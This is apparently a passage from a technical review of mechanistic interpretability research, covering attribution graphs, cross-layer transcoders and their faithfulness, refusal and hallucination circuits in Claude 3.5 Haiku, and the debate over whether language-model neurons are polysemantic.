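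Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones write most of a couplet's second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features for its sound. Replacing those sound features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% when they rhymed without this intervention. But the steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording of the second line as from the wording it had produced under steering. So these models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, which would mean choosing earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.

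The same models do plan backward over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model picked "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always picked "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Removing such planning features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many failures in the mid-sized models. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features must work largely through other features, as the edges in the graph suggest.

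### Familiar names and the default refusal

The third case from Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns a question it can't answer. When asked for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, plays, the model has a 99.7% probability of starting an apology. If the prompt is just "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation around it, the model guesses pickleball. Developers train models to avoid such guesses when acting as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted to see how the refusal works.

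One graph contains a group of "can't answer" features that outweigh the features that make the model more likely to name a sport. The group receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so it appears to be on by default. It also receives input from "unknown name" features.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball" almost every time, and the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features are at most 10% as active as they are for Batkin. To find out why, the researchers traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features. They found negative edges from features for Michael Jordan and from "known answer" features, which the Jordan features activate.

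An example with invented numbers shows how a negative connection works. Suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and any conversation contributes 5. For Batkin, an "unknown name" feature adds 2, and the total of 7 turns "can't answer" on. For Jordan, a "known answer" feature contributes −6, and the total of −1 leaves "can't answer" off. Without that negative connection, the input would be 5 and the model would be pushed towards refusing a question it can answer.

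Such a connection is easy to miss because attribution graphs leave out inactive features. The researchers knew which features to examine because they had already seen them in the Batkin graph.

Interventions supported most of this account. Raising the "known answer" features to five times their normal level in the Batkin prompt cut the probability of a refusal to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer (51%). Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to prediction, switching on the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not produce a refusal, even at 20 times their normal level. Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually strong interventions throughout and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

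The same circuit can help explain a made-up answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to the model to weaken the default refusal, even though the model didn't have a correct title to give.

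The researchers could reverse the model's response in each case. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy. Activating them for Batson made it invent a work called "The Batson Principle". These results are good evidence for one way a false answer can arise, but the researchers traced only one naturally occurring example in detail.

The researchers found a similar effect when they asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused with an apology. Features for the assistant's role and for refusal suppressed a third group of features that would have led the model to warn the user. When the researchers suppressed the features for the conversation between user and assistant, the apology disappeared and the model immediately gave a warning.

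### Shared features across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs share a part in which features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Separate features that track the language help turn the result into a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared part, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

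The researchers tested each part by swapping in features taken from English prompts. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms produced a word for "little" or "tiny" in each language. This swap needed about four times the features' normal activity to work. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the right word for "cold". Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The graphs could not show how the features for opposites lead from small to large, because that step seems to depend on where attention heads attend.

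English still has an advantage in this circuit. The shared features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to English words than to their equivalents in other languages. Features for an opening quotation mark in English also make the word "large" more likely, mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would suppress it.

To see how widespread the sharing is, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, where the model processes the words of a particular language. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

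In a preliminary follow-up from September 2025, Anthropic found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. Because longer texts could simply produce more accidental matches, the researchers compared single sentences from the beginnings and ends of translated paragraphs. Matching last sentences generally shared more features than matching first sentences, while unrelated last sentences shared fewer than unrelated first ones. This suggests that the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more of the text.

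Anthropic has released tools for drawing attribution graphs, so researchers outside the company can now look for such circuits in open models. Anthropic says it has used the tools to study multilingual representations and multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Tracing an answer back to an image

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. Its image encoder turns a picture into 256 image tokens, which pass through the language model together with the text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers and built graphs that start from both image and text tokens. To label features that respond to images, they looked at the pictures that activated each feature most and at maps of where the image encoder had attended.

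In the clearest example, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". They also ran the same words with a picture of Earth to find the features for Earth's appearance. In the Mars run, they then suppressed the features for Mars's appearance and switched on those for Earth's, much as the text example exchanged Texas for California. Later features and the answer changed to match Earth.

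Most features in the earlier layers responded to either pictures or text. Features that combined a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only from around layer 20. But some visual associations persisted deep into the network. The picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the text contained one. Given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, the model activated visual features for the numeral 3 in its middle layers, which suggests that it does part of the arithmetic with visual features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in such tasks they often couldn't distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

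They also examined why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The image encoder seems to emphasise that the picture shows a hand, and the hand features strongly activate features for "five". Features for "six" stay about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model has features for counting objects in pictures, but here the association between hands and five overwhelms them.

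The evidence for Gemma 3 is weaker than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yang and colleagues studied one model and judged the results of their interventions by inspection, without a systematic score. Labelling the features for one graph took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, before any manual grouping. They also ran their interventions on the replacement model, so the change from Mars to Earth is only indirect evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

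## Do the graphs describe the model itself or only its stand-in?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model on one prompt because error nodes correct for the differences between them. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the stricter requirement that the replacement reach its results by the same mechanism as the original.

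### The same result by a different method

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. A sparse autoencoder largely avoids this problem because it only describes activations. A transcoder replaces part of the model's computation and may use a different method. But it has to reproduce the model's results layer by layer, which limits how much its method can differ, just as two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program.

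But a transcoder can stray even within a single layer. Olah's example is a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned these same neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical. This repeated list, p, had ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

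p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

where λ and b are learned numbers. On the repeated list, one feature can now do the work of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The original network doesn't treat this list differently from any other, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the repeated list, p · x is 3, and the feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If we raise the first number to 1.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1, …), but the feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, …). Someone studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers affect one another.

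Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly off. Olah calls these results very preliminary. He doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, because superposition would add small effects to the Jacobian that a good transcoder should ignore.

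### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can differ more from the original model in how it computes because its features write to many layers. It collapses the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier into a single layer, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read but omits interactions found in the graph from separate transcoders for each layer. In that longer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful. The longer graph doesn't establish that it does, because the separate transcoders are also stand-ins for the model.

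A clearer test needs a model whose mechanism we already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a small network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer computes the AND of the results.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Four first-layer features each activated on a different one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer straight into the second layer's output, so the CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. The real network no longer gives the right answer when the link between its layers is cut. Transcoders trained separately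 for each layer kept the second step.

The training loss encourages such shortcuts, as the researchers explain in their post on the forum LessWrong. A feature's sparsity penalty depends on the length of its concatenated output vectors, so writing to additional layers adds little to it. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature does the computation and writes the results to later layers.

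The evidence that this happens in language models is indirect. In a CLT the researchers trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs from an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction.

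The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with "sell". In the graph from separate transcoders, features for forms of the word "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The model therefore seems to use general knowledge of grammar even when reciting a memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which makes the behaviour look like pure memorisation.

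The researchers concede that the CLT could be right in this case and the separate transcoders wrong. One commenter on the post objected that the example shows only that a particular CLT missed a particular feature. The researchers think the most promising fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately for each layer, which would remove the discount, but they had not tested it. Another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

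### What an intervention can confirm

To test a CLT's graph, researchers have to change features in the original model, and it isn't obvious how. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, subtracting its output at both could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already alter the output of the real MLP at layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP in that range should output if the feature had its new value. They then fix the MLPs' outputs at those values and let the model run normally after the last layer in the range. Attention patterns stay as they were on the unchanged prompt, so the test covers only the kind of effect the graph describes.

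Some of the predictions are almost certain to come true. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "Digital" contributed 3.6 to the input of "say DA_" and "National" contributed 0.4. If we reverse the activity of "Digital", its contribution becomes −3.6, the total falls from 4 to −3.2, and "say DA_" switches off. This result follows from the dictionary's weights and the fixed attention patterns, so we learn hardly anything from it about the original model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues note that the direct effect is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream.

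Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically. The effects on C and the word are the informative part of the test, because they will match the prediction only if the original model's later layers react to the loss of B in the way the dictionary implies.

An addition problem shows how far such predictions can succeed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separate paths, but the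 graph isn't precise enough to predict each answer.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed whole supernodes and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried different layer ranges and typically reported the one with the largest effect.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation of a substitute applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. But it argues that interventions such as the Texas and California swap provide a partly independent check, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If a dictionary misrepresented the original computation, many of the effects it predicted would not appear.

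### How accurate are the predictions?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph separately and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. Some of this agreement must come from the direct effects that constrained patching makes almost certain. The comparison also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Influence predicted effects on the model's output better than direct edges or a feature's activity alone.

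A harder test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where zero is perfect and predicting no change would give 1. The lowest possible error with a cosine similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the replacement model's shift was roughly the right size and most of the error was in its direction.

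The errors then compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the shift gets gradually less accurate, while its predicted size can become wildly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors constant. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and had worse errors in size. Separate transcoders for each layer performed about as well as CLTs. Predictions from a graph are therefore reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse further on. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' successful interventions, which often involved effects many layers away, though those tests required only a rough match.

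The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of the computation the dictionary covers, not how faithfully it does so. The CLT for the handmade XOR network made no errors, so its graphs would score a perfect 1 on both measures despite showing the wrong mechanism.

### A test on a known mechanism

In June 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already studied. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* concerns how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible ending is a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

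Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 sentence. The team took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely endings, then varied the starting year across about a hundred prompts and calculated how strongly each feature directly promoted every possible ending. The earlier study had used the same calculation for neurons, so Goodfire could compare the results.

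The graph led to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. Several were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, including prices and percentages, and promoted later years in the test sentence. But they didn't work much like the known neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted endings above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features were too narrow. One contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711.

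Some influential features seemed to have little to do with the task. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five. A third, which ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers and so worked against the right answer.

The narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table, as one would expect if CLTs tend to replace calculations with shortcuts, but the test doesn't establish that they do. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined results from many, and a broader selection might have given a cleaner circuit. The calculation also considers each feature in isolation, although features may work together. Goodfire reported no interventions that could show which features GPT-2 relies on.

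### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation might fit even perfect test results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards for judging explanations. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Both methods give the right answer for every input, so you can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

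Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that could carry out their steps. A match counted only if changing the activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Even under this stricter test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so testing an explanation with interventions doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

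The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least for up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Similarly, a commenter on the LessWrong post cared about unfaithfulness in CLTs only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The response was that two models could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, so faithfulness requires more than good predictions. Which standard matters depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to know whether a model reasoned or recited needs to know the method.

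Another reply is to set stricter standards for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. They also favour testing an explanation in several ways. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns, based on a replication of work on circuits in sparse models, that selecting for small circuits that perform well can produce misleading explanations.

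It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Attribution graphs leave less freedom than the circuit search Méloux and colleagues used, because the dictionary and the prompt together determine every edge before pruning. But researchers can choose among many dictionaries, and as the MIT licence example shows, that choice can change the explanation.

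### Measuring and training for faithfulness

Many papers still judge a replacement model by its outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 600-million-parameter model matched the original's top prediction on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor dictionary can't explain why a circuit was missing at that size. High agreement makes a poor dictionary less likely, but the CLT for the XOR network matched the original's output on every input and still left out a step.

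In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski used Olah's idea of comparing Jacobians to test transcoders for real language models. For a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between its Jacobian and that of the real MLP was only about 0.3. The features that closely match single neurons also reached about 0.3 by themselves, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's features therefore seem to contribute little to an accurate account of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

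The researchers also examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models). They regard this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't reflect the original computation. Both results warrant some caution, because superposition would lower the Jacobian score even for a good transcoder, and the researchers did not test how the transcoders respond to larger interventions.

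Training can also target faithfulness directly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse transcoders to capture how the MLP layers of a base model changed when developers turned it into a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Adding the transcoders reduced this to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features, and to 9.2% with 10. Ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP layers, which isn't sparse, reduced it to 8.5%.

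The training included an extra term called a bridging loss. To test its effect, the researchers trained a version without it and swapped some of that version's layers into the reasoning model. The version's internal activations still closely matched the reasoning model's, but when layers from the two were combined, the output probabilities diverged much more than they did with the bridging loss.

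## Could neurons, curves or pieces of the weights be better units?

A transcoder can reach the same result as the model by a different method because it is a separate network with its own units. Researchers could avoid that risk by using units that the model already contains. These could be its neurons, the curved shapes that its activations trace out as some quantity varies, or small pieces of its weight matrices. Goodfire has published research on all three.

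### Counting neurons in the right place

Unlike dictionary features, neurons need no separate training, and they make up the whole MLP layer, so a graph of neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs. Researchers set neurons aside because many seemed polysemantic, and because circuits built from them seemed to need far too many units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the second reason rests on an unfair comparison.

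Their test uses subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put a second noun in the way, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" rather than "do". The researchers give every unit a score for its importance and keep only the highest-scoring ones. They set all the others to their average over the dataset, then measure m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one:

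share of behaviour kept = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the result when every unit is set to its average. If the preference for the right verb is 4 in the full model, 0 in the averaged model and 3.8 in the circuit, the circuit keeps 95% of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it concerns only the output, which is a weaker requirement than using the same mechanism. They also run the reverse test: they set the circuit's units to their averages and keep everything else, which should destroy the preference.

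Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual procedure. First, they changed which numbers count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output after the down-projection, the matrix that multiplies each neuron's activation by its output vector and adds up the results. This step mixes all the neurons together, so the individual numbers are as hard to interpret as those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this step, where the nonlinear function still acts on each neuron separately. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

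The other change concerns how to score importance. Most researchers use integrated gradients, a method that moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting prompt ("The parent") to its value on the real one, and averages the output's sensitivity along the way. This is noisy in deep models, and it took ten backward passes here. The replacement, called RelP, takes one. It holds constant the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, much as an attribution graph does, and calculates

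score = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × slope

where the slope is how much m changes per unit of activation in this linear stand-in. The stand-in serves only to choose the neurons. The test itself runs on the original model.

With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result, about as few units as the SAE circuits needed. These 200 neurons tell singular from plural. Processing the whole sentence takes more than these neurons. The others still contribute their averages, which can supply everything that the test sentences have in common, and the attention heads keep running.

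Connections are less sparse. Starting from the thousand highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to keep just over 80% of the behaviour.

### Dallas again, in neurons

The same researchers repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained for conversation. Their method selected 257 neurons for the question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful, automatically written labels and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder.

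Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Strikingly, a different model and a different kind of unit gave the same groups, although the researchers knew in advance which groups to look for. Some of the labels fit loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has a label about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so neurons need grouping just as dictionary features do. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, its graphs,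 like attribution graphs, also don't show how those patterns are computed.

By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders outperformed neurons. They kept neurons whose activity exceeded a threshold, whereas Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on a particular answer. These methods can select different neurons, because a neuron can be very active on account of the topic without affecting the choice between "is" and "are", while a weakly active neuron determines it. Arora and colleagues also point out that the 2025 study never ran its own tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features. But their agreement test compares neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neurons can be a poor summary of everything an MLP layer does on a token and still form a small circuit for one contrast.

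### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Small circuits are of limited use if the neurons in them are polysemantic. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most are not. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped make the case for polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In*, but now thinks he and his coauthors misread the evidence.

The best-known example was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Fox faces and pointed flames also activate it, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases make the new reading more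 than a redescription, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect that the neuron would respond to flames or fail to respond to a Dobermann.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, as superposition would predict. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from that particular combination. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and later recovers it.

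Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. To find out why, Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had a single car neuron where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

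The essay explains most of what still looks polysemantic by "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron looks polysemantic if we compare only "iy" and "do it yourself", but "diy" connects the two.

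*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same image network and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. This is some evidence against using neurons as the units, because it suggests that even a network with many clean neurons can hold features that no single neuron represents.

### What 90% of neuron poles means

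According to Cammarata's figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the simple neuron described at the start, negative activations never occur. Most current models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the stream x:

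n = SiLU(x · w₁) × (x · w₂)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate that opens or shuts the neuron. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the first sum is 3, the gate's value is about 2.9. A second sum of 2 then gives an activation of about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the stream. A second sum of −2 gives about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and they can occur on different kinds of input.

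SiLU also lets slightly negative numbers through the gate instead of setting them to zero. Many earlier analyses looked only at large positive activations, but *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) found that models use this negative region in a small group of neurons that distinguish similar inputs.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better. Each neuron has two poles, so if 10% of poles lack a single main function, up to 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. Also, a neuron with one clear function at each pole still has two functions.

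The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, though many readers compared the two. The older figure concerns GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model, and comes from a stricter test. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and only 5,203 of about 307,000 descriptions accounted for more than half the variation in the neuron's activity (see *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). An interpretable neuron could fail this test because its description was bad. The new audit tests whether a pole has one main job, and the result depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

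Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. Only the remaining gap, between 70% and 90%, could reflect cleaner models, though this comparison is imperfect because the first figure counts neurons and the second counts poles.

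### Are related meanings one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Nanda thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The history of the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" explains why the two share a neuron, but someone who finds that neuron active in a graph still has to work out which was in the text. One label is enough if later layers treat both the same way, but if those layers use other neurons to tell the two apart, the diagram has to include those neurons too.

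Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might help carry out a dangerous plan when it is active together with, say, one for socks. Labels for single neurons would not show a meaning that exists only in the combination.

Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap.

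Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They shift the question from which texts activate a neuron to what it does in the circuits it belongs to, and sort these uses into "modes". One Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Their tests of the descriptions include using them to predict a neuron's activity and to write new texts that should activate it. Such tests are a better answer to the charge of looseness than a percentage is, because vague descriptions make poor predictions.

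*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, examines the claim of sparsity. The companion paper's figures come from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" whose MLP layers consist of many blocks, only a few of which run on any token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest because it has so many more in total.

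By that measure, the largest Gemma 3 uses more than 280,000 neurons on each token, whereas the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the transcoder reproduced its model far less accurately, but accuracy alone is unlikely to explain a roughly thousandfold difference. A full diagram made of neurons might be too large to read even if its individual nodes were clear.

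Looking at what neurons output may help more than looking at what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. The inputs have nothing in common, and the automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but its output is the same in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

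If many neurons resemble this one, polysemanticity will look worse from the input side than from the output side.

### Quantities that lie along a curve

Some properties, such as the day of the week, don't suit separate units of any kind because their values have an order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that several language models arrange the days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

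In an idealised version, day number k lies at an angle of k × 360/7 degrees, with coordinates

(cos(360k/7), sin(360k/7))

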